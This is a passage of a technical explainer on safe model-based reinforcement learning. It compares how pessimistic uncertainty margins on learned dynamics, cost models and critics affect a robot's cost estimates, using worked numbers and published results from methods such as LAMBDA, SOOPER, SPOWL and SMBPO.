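Instead of taking the maximum of the five models' expected costs, the agent could add two standard deviations to their mean. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so this gives 0.96, well above the maximum of 0.81. With so few models, an arbitrary convention for calculating the variance can change the decision. If the agent divides by four instead of five, as many statistics packages do, it gets 1.02 and rejects the shortcut.

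Random sampling lowers the estimate. If the agent draws five times from these models with replacement, it misses the model with $p=0.18$ in 33% of cases, and the highest expected cost among the draws averages 0.74.

Randomness in the simulated runs has the opposite effect. A single run has a cost of 4.5 if the robot gets stuck and 0 otherwise. If the agent simulates each of the five models once and keeps the highest cost, the estimate is 4.5 whenever the robot gets stuck in at least one run. This happens 42% of the time, so the estimate averages 1.87, more than double the worst expected cost. LAMBDA (As et al.), which keeps the worst of five sampled models, also draws one sequence per model from each starting state.

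Averaging many runs of each model before taking the maximum removes this excess, but it requires many runs when hazards are rare. To estimate the cost under the worst model with a standard error of 0.05, the agent needs about 1,200 runs of that model, or 6,000 for all five. Training a separate critic for each model does the same averaging over many updates.

### Growth with the horizon

The shortcut involves one uncertain step. Over a long task the agent has to combine many, and the rule for combining them can matter more than the uncertainty at any one step. Suppose the standard deviation of the cost estimate is 0.01 at every step and $\gamma=0.99$. Adding standard deviations, which assumes that all the errors have the same sign, and adding variances, which assumes that they are independent, give totals of

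$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,0.01=\frac{0.01}{1-\gamma}=1.0,\qquad \sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{2t}\,0.01^2}=\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\approx0.07 .$$

A penalty on each step's cost adds up the discounted standard deviations, while an uncertainty Bellman equation adds up the discounted variances, whose square root gives the total standard deviation. If every step of an infinite horizon is equally uncertain, the first total is $\sqrt{(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)}$ times the second, or about 14 times when $\gamma = 0.99$.

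Uncertainty about the dynamics can grow much faster. In the last two columns below, the nominal model predicts that the robot stays safe forever, but the true probability of entering a permanent hazard, with a cost of 1 per step, could be as high as 0.01 at each step.

| $\gamma$ | Largest possible total | Cost uncertainty, standard deviations added | Cost uncertainty, variances added | Worst-case dynamics | Dynamics penalty |
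|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.22 | 909 | 9,990 |

The worst-case cost levels off as it approaches the largest possible total cost, but the penalty keeps growing, roughly with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Like the original simulation lemma, it keeps counting newly misplaced probability after the total misplaced probability exceeds 1. At $\gamma=0.999$, the penalty is ten times the largest possible total cost. The agent can cap the estimate at that maximum, but then every policy with a little uncertainty at each step would look as bad as one that incurs the maximum cost at every step.

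The weight that Wendl and colleagues derive for SOOPER contains the same factor, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. If the uncertainty is the same at every step, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the weight by 11 and the discounted number of steps by 10, so the total margin grows 110-fold. This is one reason practitioners tune the weight instead of using the derived value.

Adding variances would avoid much of this growth, but only if the errors are independent. Independence is most plausible when the agent keeps separate data for each state and visits each state at most once per episode. In most applications, at least one of the following breaks the assumption.

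The robot may return to the same state, where it meets the same error in the estimated cost. A stuck robot stays in one state forever, so the same unknown $c$ enters the total at every step. In the shortcut example, the worst cost model adds 0.09 to the estimate. An agent that treated the errors at each step as independent and added their variances would add only about 0.02. Its estimate would then be 0.47, although one of its own cost models gives 0.54.

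The dynamics in different states can also share a cause, such as a worn tyre that affects a car at every corner. A neural network links its predictions across states even where the real dynamics are unrelated, because it uses the same weights for every state.

Finally, the policy search tends to pick routes whose costs the model underestimates, so the errors on the chosen route are a biased sample, even when errors were independent before the search.

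Even weak dependence matters. If every pair of step errors has correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the total is

$$0.01\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1-\gamma^2}+\frac{\rho}{(1-\gamma)^2}} .$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ this is 0.07 for $\rho=0$, 0.12 for $\rho=0.01$ and 0.32 for $\rho=0.1$. A correlation that would be hard to detect in the data can therefore make a margin calculated by assuming independence several times too small. Using a separate critic for each model requires no assumption about $\rho$.

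### Signs of conservatism in experiments

Published results show how much of the budget a trained agent leaves unused, but not the size of the margin itself. LAMBDA left 55% unused on PointGoal1, 64% on PointGoal2 and 54% on DoggoGoal1, compared with 8% to 14% on the other three tasks. As and colleagues also trained a version with no safety term. Their appendix reports similar returns for the two versions except on PointGoal2 and DoggoGoal1, though the main text describes the PointGoal2 results as similar too. An oversized margin could explain both the lost reward and the unused budget there. On PointGoal1, however, the agent left a similar share unused and lost no reward, so unused budget alone doesn't show that a margin is too large.

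In Ma and colleagues' experiments with a running robot, the agent left 27% of its cost limit unused when the penalty weight was fixed at 1. With a weight of 10, it left 96% unused and its return was −37, slightly below the −29 from random actions. With the adaptive weight, it left 5% unused, which is what the feedback rule was designed to do. The weights aren't comparable between tasks because Ma and colleagues rescaled the uncertainty for the image-based task, by a factor of 10,000 according to their text and 100,000 according to their table of settings.

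A pessimistic estimate can make an agent less cautious if it replaces something cruder. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* compares its fixed policy with and without the shield. The unshielded policy also takes the budget as an input but made little use of it on the DarkRoom grid. With a budget near 1, its total return stayed below 10, while the shielded policy earned more than 40 within the same budget. Averaged over all budgets, the shield raised return by 54% and cut cost by 44%. The paper suggests that the shield was too strict on HalfCheetah because the model's prediction error was largest there.

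How the agent uses an estimate in training also affects how fast it learns and how much reward it earns. Wendl and colleagues paired SOOPER's run-time check with a standard constrained solver, which trains the policy directly on predicted costs and doesn't end rollouts where the check would trigger. Both this version and the original SOOPER were safe, as the theory predicts, because both fall back to the cautious policy based on the same penalised estimate. The standard-solver version learned more slowly and ended with lower reward.

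None of these experiments varies only where the margin is applied. LAMBDA's comparison with averaging changes the reward and cost estimates together. Ma and colleagues vary the penalty's weight, while Wendl and colleagues vary both the weight and the cautious policy. The Q-barrier ablations vary the number of candidate actions and the rule for filtering them. The SPOWL experiments come closest because they move the maximum over five critics from the training targets to the policy's constraint, but they don't compare this maximum with a margin on the dynamics.

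A direct test would give one agent a fixed set of models and apply the margin in different places. It would also need to try several widths for each margin and compare rewards at equal real cost. With only one width, a penalty could look worse than a worst-case search just because its weight was too high.

### What each margin costs to compute

The table assumes five models or critics wherever a method uses several. It leaves out the networks for reward, which every method needs.

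| Method | Simulated rollouts per starting state | Networks | Sets of weights in memory | Inner optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 1 | 1 dynamics, 1 cost, 1 critic | 3 | None |
| Worst dynamics, learned adversary | 1, plus those that train the adversary | 5 dynamics, 1 cost, 1 critic, 1 adversary | 8 | Adversary training, repeated as the policy changes |
| Worst of five sampled models | 5 | 1 dynamics, 1 cost, 1 critic | 3, plus saved weights for sampling | None |
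| Dynamics penalty | 1 | 5 dynamics, 1 cost, 1 critic | 7 | None |
| Cost-model margin | 1 | 1 dynamics, 5 cost, 1 critic | 7 | None |
| Five critics, one model | 1 | 1 dynamics, 1 cost, 5 critics | 7 | None |
| Five critics, five models | 5 | 5 dynamics, 1 cost, 5 critics | 11 | None |

An image-based dynamics model can be much larger than a cost model or critic whose input is the dynamics model's compressed internal state, so five cost models may take less memory than a second dynamics model.

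A penalty also saves less computation than the number of rollouts suggests. The agent has to run all five dynamics networks to measure disagreement at a simulated step, so one penalised rollout takes as many dynamics predictions as five ordinary ones. The penalty still saves computation because the policy and critic train on one trajectory instead of five, and the agent doesn't have to search for a worst model.

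As and colleagues measured LAMBDA's training time on a single Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. Each gradient step took about 0.5 seconds, and a million real steps took about 18 hours. With 100 gradient steps per 1,000-step episode, the gradient steps account for roughly 14 of those hours. For the simplest robot, a million steps would take only about half an hour of real time, so computation limits the speed of learning more than data collection does. Sampling one model instead of five would cut the 12 million simulated steps per episode by four fifths, but it would reduce the training time by less, because the agent would still have to train the world model on images.

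LAMBDA approximates its posterior with SWAG instead of an ensemble. This clearly saves computation, because As and colleagues train one world model instead of five. It is less certain to save memory, because their settings include an averaging buffer of 20 models. If the buffer holds full copies of the weights, it takes more storage than the weights of a five-network ensemble.

Ma and colleagues write that their method "adds negligible computational overhead". This is plausible for the running robot, because the planner already uses an ensemble and the penalty uses standard deviations that the networks already predict. On the image-based task, the world model was a single network, so they had to train five more networks to measure disagreement. They report about 10 hours per run on one GTX 2080 Ti but give no time for the same planner without the penalty.

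The planner itself takes much more computation. For each action of the running robot, it evaluates 500 sequences of 30 steps and repeats the search five times, for a total of 75,000 simulated steps. That is 75 million over a 1,000-step episode, about six times LAMBDA's figure, though with a much smaller model. Ten hours for 100,000 real steps averages 0.36 seconds per step, including model training, whereas SOOPER's remote-controlled car needs a new action every 17 milliseconds. A planner also has to repeat its search for as long as the robot is in use, while an agent with a trained policy does most of its computation beforehand.

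In the most recent comparison, Wendl and colleagues (2026) measured real steps per second during training on five tasks. SOOPER wasn't significantly slower than the other methods. They all used the same model-based architecture, so the comparison shows that tracking costs and ending rollouts early add little time, but not how much computation an ensemble adds over a single model.

Some methods need extra computation each time the robot acts. SOOPER evaluates one penalised critic for the proposed action. The filter by Curi and colleagues searches for a safe action and the worst dynamics at every step, in addition to training an adversary. The Q-barrier shield evaluates its critics without simulating anything at run time. For continuous actions, it samples eight candidates and evaluates every critic on each, which takes 32 evaluations with four critics. In the paper's tests, changing the number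 of candidates between 4 and 32 made little difference for the point and car robots. On the two tasks with target speeds, larger sets raised both return and cost, so the amount of computation also affected how cautious the agent was.

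## Counting the same uncertainty twice, or missing it

An agent can have margins in several places, and designers who add them separately can account for one unknown quantity twice and leave another with no margin. To check for both errors, suppose the agent learns the value of one unknown, such as the probability $p$ that the warehouse robot gets stuck when it takes the shortcut, and the value matches the nominal prediction. The agent then recomputes every margin. If two margins shrink, both were accounting for uncertainty about $p$. If none shrinks, the agent had no protection against being wrong about $p$.

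Two margins can both depend on $p$ without making the total too high. When both shrink in the test, a second check is needed: whether the agent would incur the whole estimated cost in at least one plausible state of the world. If there is no such state, the agent is double counting.

In the shortcut example, the expected cost is $9pc$, where $c$ is the cost per step of being stuck. Across the dynamics models, $p$ ranges from 0.02 to 0.18, with a mean of 0.10. Across the cost models, $c$ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.5. The nominal estimate is 0.45, and the worst combination of models gives 0.972.

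### Which margins overlap

An agent double counts dynamics uncertainty if it simulates the worst dynamics model and also adds a per-step penalty for that uncertainty. The worst model gives 0.81 and the penalty adds 0.72, for a total of 1.53. If the agent learned that $p$ is 0.10, the estimate would fall to 0.45, because both margins would disappear. With $c=0.5$, the total of 1.53 would be right only if $p$ were 0.34, far outside the range of the models.

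The penalty is derived to account for the possibility that the true dynamics are worse than the nominal model. If the agent already simulates the worst model in the plausible set, adding the penalty counts the same uncertainty twice, because the set contains nothing worse. Wendl and colleagues use the penalty instead of the worst model.

Double counting also delays learning. If uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, the agent with both margins needs about 3.9 times as much data on the shortcut before its estimate falls to a budget of 1.0. With the penalty alone, it needs 1.7 times as much.

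The same mistake is harder to see when the margins are in different parts of the program. Suppose the agent adds the penalty to every simulated step's cost, trains five critics on those costs, each in its own dynamics model, and takes the highest estimate. The critic trained with $p=0.18$ estimates $0.81+0.72=1.53$, as before. If all five critics had instead trained on the mean model, they would estimate about 1.17 and differ only because of their own fitting errors. Taking the maximum would then cover those errors, which the penalty doesn't.

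Choosing a worst case again at each bootstrap can also count an unknown twice, even though the program contains only one maximum. In the earlier example of two junctions and one oil patch, an agent that switched models between junctions counted the cost of two skids when only one was possible. If the cause were a worn tyre instead, the robot really could skid twice. The same model would be the worst at both junctions, so choosing again would add no extra pessimism.

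The test shows a different problem in LAMBDA, which keeps the worst of five sampled models. With one simulated run per model, the highest of the five costs in the shortcut example averages 1.87. If the agent learned that $p$ is exactly 0.10, all five models would agree, but the highest of five runs would still average 1.84. Nearly all of this margin therefore comes from chance in the simulated runs, not from uncertainty about $p$.

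*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* takes a maximum over critics both in training and at deployment. Each training target uses the higher of two critics, drawn from four with replacement, so a quarter of the draws pick the same critic twice. If the critics' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, this raises the average target by about $0.42\sigma$. At deployment, the shield uses the highest of all four critics, which adds about $1.03\sigma$. Both margins would vanish if the critics agreed everywhere. The margins overlap only partly, because the training maximum covers errors at the next step and the deployment maximum covers errors at the current one. But each critic learns from its targets, so both margins can include some of the same error.

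A dynamics penalty combined with a cost-model margin passes the test. The cost-model margin is $9\times0.10\times0.1=0.09$, which brings the estimate to $0.45+0.72+0.09=1.26$. Learning $p$ removes only the penalty, and learning $c$ removes only the cost-model margin.

| Margins | Estimate | If the agent learns $p=0.10$ | If the agent learns $c=0.5$ | Charges twice for $p$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
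| Worst dynamics model plus penalty | 1.53 | 0.45 | 1.53 | Yes |
| Penalised critics, each with its own model | 1.53 | 0.45 | 1.53 | Yes |
| Penalised critics, all on the mean model | 1.17 | 0.45 | 1.17 | No |
| Penalty plus cost-model margin | 1.26 | 0.54 | 1.17 | No |
| Worst combination of models | 0.972 | 0.54 | 0.81 | No |

The estimate of 1.26 is still above the worst combination because the penalty again uses the largest possible cost. With the cost models' highest prediction instead, the penalty is 0.432 and the total is exactly 0.972. Learning $c$ would now reduce both margins, but they don't count the same uncertainty twice, because the robot would really incur the full 0.972 if $p=0.18$ and $c=0.6$.

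Adding margins can also underestimate the worst-case cost. If the agent computes the worst-dynamics margin with the mean cost (0.36) and the cost margin with the mean dynamics (0.09), the total is 0.90. This omits 0.072, the extra cost when getting stuck is both more likely and has a higher cost than expected. To include it, the agent has to use the pessimistic cost inside the worst dynamics model.

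### The Lagrange multiplier and the penalty weight

Raising a Lagrange multiplier also makes an agent more cautious, but it doesn't add a margin. It gives estimated cost more weight in the objective, whereas raising a penalty weight changes the estimate itself.

As and colleagues update the multiplier by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\mu\,(\hat J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is a positive coefficient. Suppose the budget is 0.6 and the policy takes the shortcut. With the nominal estimate of 0.45, the bracket is −0.15, so the multiplier falls at every update. Starting from 3 with $\mu=1$, it reaches zero after 20 updates, and the agent then ignores cost altogether. With the penalised estimate of 1.17, the bracket is +0.57, and the multiplier rises until the policy stops taking the shortcut.

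The multiplier and the penalty weight also affect routes differently. Suppose a second route has the same nominal cost of 0.45, but the agent knows its dynamics well. Doubling the multiplier doubles how heavily the estimated cost of each route counts against it. Doubling the penalty weight raises the shortcut's estimated cost from 1.17 to 1.89 but leaves the second route's at 0.45.

The notation makes them easy to confuse. Wendl and colleagues write their penalty weight as $\lambda$, although it isn't a Lagrange multiplier. As and colleagues call $\mu$ a penalty term, but it multiplies the amount by which estimated cost exceeds the budget and has nothing to do with uncertainty.

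An agent could adjust both the multiplier and the penalty weight from real episodes. One high-cost episode would then make it more cautious in two ways, even if its margins didn't overlap. Designers who want to know which adjustment helped need to hold either the multiplier or the weight fixed.

### Overlap as insurance

Overlapping margins are defensible because any estimate of uncertainty may be too small, particularly one from five networks trained on the same data. If the true $p$ were 0.34, the shortcut's cost would be 1.53, and only the agent that counted the uncertainty twice would have estimated a cost at least that high.

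The alternative is to use a single, wider margin. Tripling the worst-dynamics margin also gives $0.45+3\times0.36=1.53$. The next table compares the two approaches when the true $p$ is 0.34, where tripling is the right correction.

| True cost per step when stuck | Worst dynamics plus penalty | Tripled worst-dynamics margin | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
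| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, but the cost models predict 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 1.53 |

In the first four rows, where the cost models are right, the wider single margin is exact. The overlapping margins are too small for the most severe hazard and too large for the mild ones. The last row supports the defence, because the penalty doesn't depend on the cost models and still gives some protection when they miss the hazard. But the penalty protects only where the dynamics models disagree, so it wouldn't help in a painted lane where the robot moves normally.

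To recalibrate the margin, the agent can compare the model's predictions with real transitions that it kept out of training. It divides each error by the predicted uncertainty and chooses $\beta$ so that, for example, 95% of the errors fall within $\beta$ units. The calculation has to allow for noise. Suppose the model's epistemic uncertainty is correctly 1 cm, and the robot's wheels add random slips of 2 cm. The errors have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx2.2$ cm, so an agent that ignored the noise would choose $\beta\approx4.4$ when 1.96 was enough. If more data reduced the epistemic uncertainty to 0.1 cm, the same procedure would give $\beta\approx39$, so the margin would only shrink from about 4.4 cm to 3.9 cm, and further learning would barely reduce it.

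Recalibration is the better first step when real transitions cover the states and actions the policy reaches, because it sets the margin from measured errors. Adding two margins from the same ensemble also scales up its disagreement, but by a factor nobody chose. Neither approach helps where the ensemble members agree on a wrong answer, because their disagreement is then zero and scaling it adds no margin. Wang and colleagues caution that uncertainty estimates can degrade when the data change.

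A second margin is easier to justify as insurance when it comes from a different source than the first, such as a designer's map of the pedestrian lane. But overlapping margins can make an agent too cautious. According to the Q-barrier study, overly pessimistic cost estimates can steer its agent away from useful actions.

### When no margin covers the error

When the true $p$ is 0.18, the shortcut has a true expected cost of 0.81, which exceeds the budget of 0.6. An agent with five critics trained on the mean model estimates the cost at 0.45 and accepts the shortcut. Taking the maximum of the critics' estimates doesn't help, because all five have learned the same wrong probability. If the agent learned $p$, no margin would shrink, because none of the margins accounted for uncertainty about $p$.

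A safety check can have the same weakness. The SPOWL agent in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* chooses between an action from its planner and one from its trained policy. It takes the planned action only if the critics' average estimates give it at least as much reward as the policy's action and no more cost. But the planner has already used those critics to score its plans, and the critics learned from targets that depend on the same dynamics network. If the critics underestimate the cost of a planned action, both the planner and the check can miss the error. However, an error that lowers both actions' estimated costs equally doesn't change which one looks safer.

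An agent may also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. CAP's penalty for its running robot used the noise its networks predicted rather than the disagreement between them. In the shortcut example, the outcome at $p=0.10$ has a standard deviation of 0.3. A penalty that used this as its uncertainty would add $0.9\times0.3\times10=2.7$, even if the agent knew $p$ exactly.

The opposite error, leaving disagreement between the models out of the penalty, is more dangerous. If three models give the robot a probability of 0 of getting stuck in an unfamiliar corner and two give it a probability of 1, CAP's penalty is zero. A penalty based on the largest difference from the mean probability of 0.4 would be $0.9\times0.6\times10=5.4$.

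A short horizon can leave out most of the cost that a margin should cover. If a planner simulates three steps of the shortcut and has no critic, it counts only two steps of being stuck. Even the worst dynamics model then gives a cost of $(0.9+0.81)\times0.18\times0.5\approx0.15$. The 0.6 budget, scaled to three steps, is about 0.16, so the planner would still accept the shortcut.

The SPOWL paper tests a planner of this kind. It calculates that a 200-step episode could accumulate about 70 violations with a three-step horizon and a limit of 1 on predicted cost. Much lower limits kept the agent safe but greatly reduced its reward. The paper also finds that the planner earned reward sooner than one with a critic, partly because it underestimated cost early in training, when it had few unsafe examples.

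Ensemble members can share an error even when each has its own dynamics network. Thomas and colleagues train every member on all the data, so the members differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. If the robot had driven only on dry floors, all five models might estimate $p$ at 0.18 or less, although it is 0.5 on a wet floor. The true cost there would be 2.25, higher than even the double-counted estimate of 1.53. This is the same problem as with the unseen pedestrian lane, except that the error is in the dynamics instead of the cost.

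An agent can also measure uncertainty and use it for something other than pessimism. As and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Zanger and colleagues that uses model uncertainty to limit how much wrong predictions influence policy training. This may stop the policy from learning from bad simulations, but it doesn't raise the estimated cost of going where the model is uncertain.

### Averaging over the ensemble

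Thomas and colleagues' method, SMBPO, is pessimistic in theory but averages over its ensemble in practice. It has no separate cost budget. Instead, it gives a reward of $-C$ per step, forever, once the agent enters an unsafe state. The theoretical version learns a value that satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\hat T(s,a)$ is a set of possible next states that includes the true one. The minimum assumes the worst of these states at every step. Thomas and colleagues prove that if some action's value is at least that of earning the minimum reward forever, the action with the highest value is safe. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, and that an unavoidable violation happens within $H^*$ steps. It also requires

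$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H^*=10$, a value of $C=0.11$ is large enough.

In the practical algorithm, each simulated step uses a randomly chosen ensemble member, and the critic learns the average of the resulting targets. Thomas and colleagues report that the average worked better than the minimum, which they thought was probably too conservative and discouraged exploration.

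If the agent averages the models' predictions instead of taking their minimum, $C$ can be too small to keep it from choosing a risky route. Suppose four of five models predict that a fast route leads to a state worth 90, and the fifth predicts that it leads to an unsafe state, worth $-0.11/(1-0.99)=-11$. A slow route leads to a state worth 60 in every model. If both routes give the same immediate reward, an agent that uses the minimum chooses the slow one. The average for the fast route is $0.8\times90-0.2\times11=69.8$, so an agent that uses the average chooses the fast one. $C$ would have to exceed 4 to rule out every such gamble, including those where the other four models predict the highest possible value of 100.

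SMBPO still uses the lower of two critics' estimates in its targets. This is pessimistic about safety because the estimates include the penalty for unsafe states. But both critics learn from the same pooled data, so taking the lower estimate accounts only for their fitting errors. In the shortcut example, choosing models at random gives an average $p$ of 0.10 and therefore a cost of 0.45, the same as with no margin.

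The theoretical version can choose a different model at every step, like the agent that predicts two skids, so it may have counted the same uncertainty many times and been too conservative. Thomas and colleagues switched to the average, which doesn't count that uncertainty at all. Training a separate critic for each model and taking the lowest value would have been a compromise.

SMBPO nevertheless had far fewer violations than several model-free methods on simulated running and walking tasks, with comparable reward. A violation meant falling over or touching the ground with the head. Untrained robots probably do this often, so a model can learn to predict it well without a margin. The result is weaker evidence for tasks where the dangerous event is rare.

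### SafeDreamer and low measured cost

SafeDreamer, a 2024 world-model agent by Huang, Ji and colleagues, appears to leave out the uncertainty term altogether. It combines a trained policy with constrained cross-entropy planning, a search that keeps only action sequences whose predicted cost is below a limit. According to the SPOWL paper, this kind of planning treats the model's cost estimates as exact. If SafeDreamer adds no correction elsewhere, it would accept the shortcut at a budget of 0.6 when its model has $p=0.10$.

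A low measured cost doesn't show whether an agent has such a correction, because an agent that hardly moves can have a very low cost whether or not its estimates allow for uncertainty. SPOWL's developers trained SafeDreamer on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using position and distance readings instead of the camera images used in SafeDreamer's original tests. Its average cost was zero on four of the tasks. On two of those four, which used walking robots, it failed to learn the task, and in one case it couldn't start collecting data because some episodes were too short. On the other two, it earned well under half of SPOWL's reward.

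On a simpler goal-reaching task, SafeDreamer earned a reward of 12.0 with an average cost of 10.3, while SPOWL earned 26.9 with a cost of 1.5. SPOWL has no margin for dynamics uncertainty either, only its cost-model margin and strict cost limit, so the comparison can't show how much an uncertainty term matters.

### Checking one part at a time

Total cost alone doesn't show which part of the agent is wrong, so each part needs its own test. To test the cost model, the agent can run new episodes and compare the predicted cost of each real state with the recorded cost. This comparison doesn't involve the dynamics model. It is more useful to measure what share of unsafe steps the cost model misses, and how often the true cost exceeds the pessimistic one, than to measure the model's average error.

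Designers can test the dynamics model without the cost model's errors by scoring simulated states with the true cost function. They start the dynamics model from a recorded state, replay the recorded actions, and compare the total cost with the real total over the same steps. If the dynamics are noisy, they need to average both totals over many runs. Scoring the states is easy when they include the robot's position and there is a map of the hazards. With an image-based model, someone may have to reconstruct and label the simulated scenes.

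The error in predicted cost matters more than the distance between the predicted and real states. The Q-barrier study measured both, using the difference between the critics' estimates at the two states as the cost error. Of its five tasks, HalfCheetah had the largest state prediction error, about 18 times that on the DarkRoom grid, but the smallest resulting change in estimated cost, about an eighth of DarkRoom's. This weakens the paper's suggestion that prediction error made the shield too strict on HalfCheetah, although both comparisons are rough because the tasks differ in scale.

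A critic's estimates need to be compared with both long model rollouts and real episodes. Rollouts in the model that trained the critic, scored with the same cost model, show its fitting error without putting anyone at risk. Real episodes under the same policy show its total error, including any error from the model. In the example with a budget of 0.6, the critics estimate 0.45, long rollouts in the mean model also average 0.45, and real episodes average 0.81. The critics therefore have no fitting error, and the whole error of 0.36 comes from the dynamics.

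That last comparison requires many real passes through the shortcut. The cost of a pass is 0 if the robot gets through and 4.5 on average if it gets stuck, so estimating the mean to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 300 passes. The robot would get stuck in about 54 of them. Where that many failures are unacceptable, the agent has to rely on the separate tests of the cost model and the dynamics, which can use data it already has.

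The separate tests may not account for the whole error. Suppose the true values are $p=0.18$ and $c=0.6$, so the true cost is 0.972. Correcting only the cost model raises the nominal estimate by 0.09, and correcting only the dynamics raises it by 0.36. Correcting both raises it by 0.522, which is 0.072 more than the sum of the separate increases.

Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether an error changes a decision, such as which plan the agent considers safe. Correcting $p$ from 0.10 to 0.18 raises the estimate from 0.45 to 0.81. This doesn't change the decision at a budget of 1.0, but at 0.6 it makes the agent reject the shortcut. They also recommend checking whether the planner favours uncertain predictions. One way is to compare the ensemble's disagreement along the chosen plans with its disagreement along the rejected ones. If disagreement is higher along the chosen plans, the optimiser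 may be exploiting the model's errors, and a margin calibrated on ordinary driving is probably too small for those plans.
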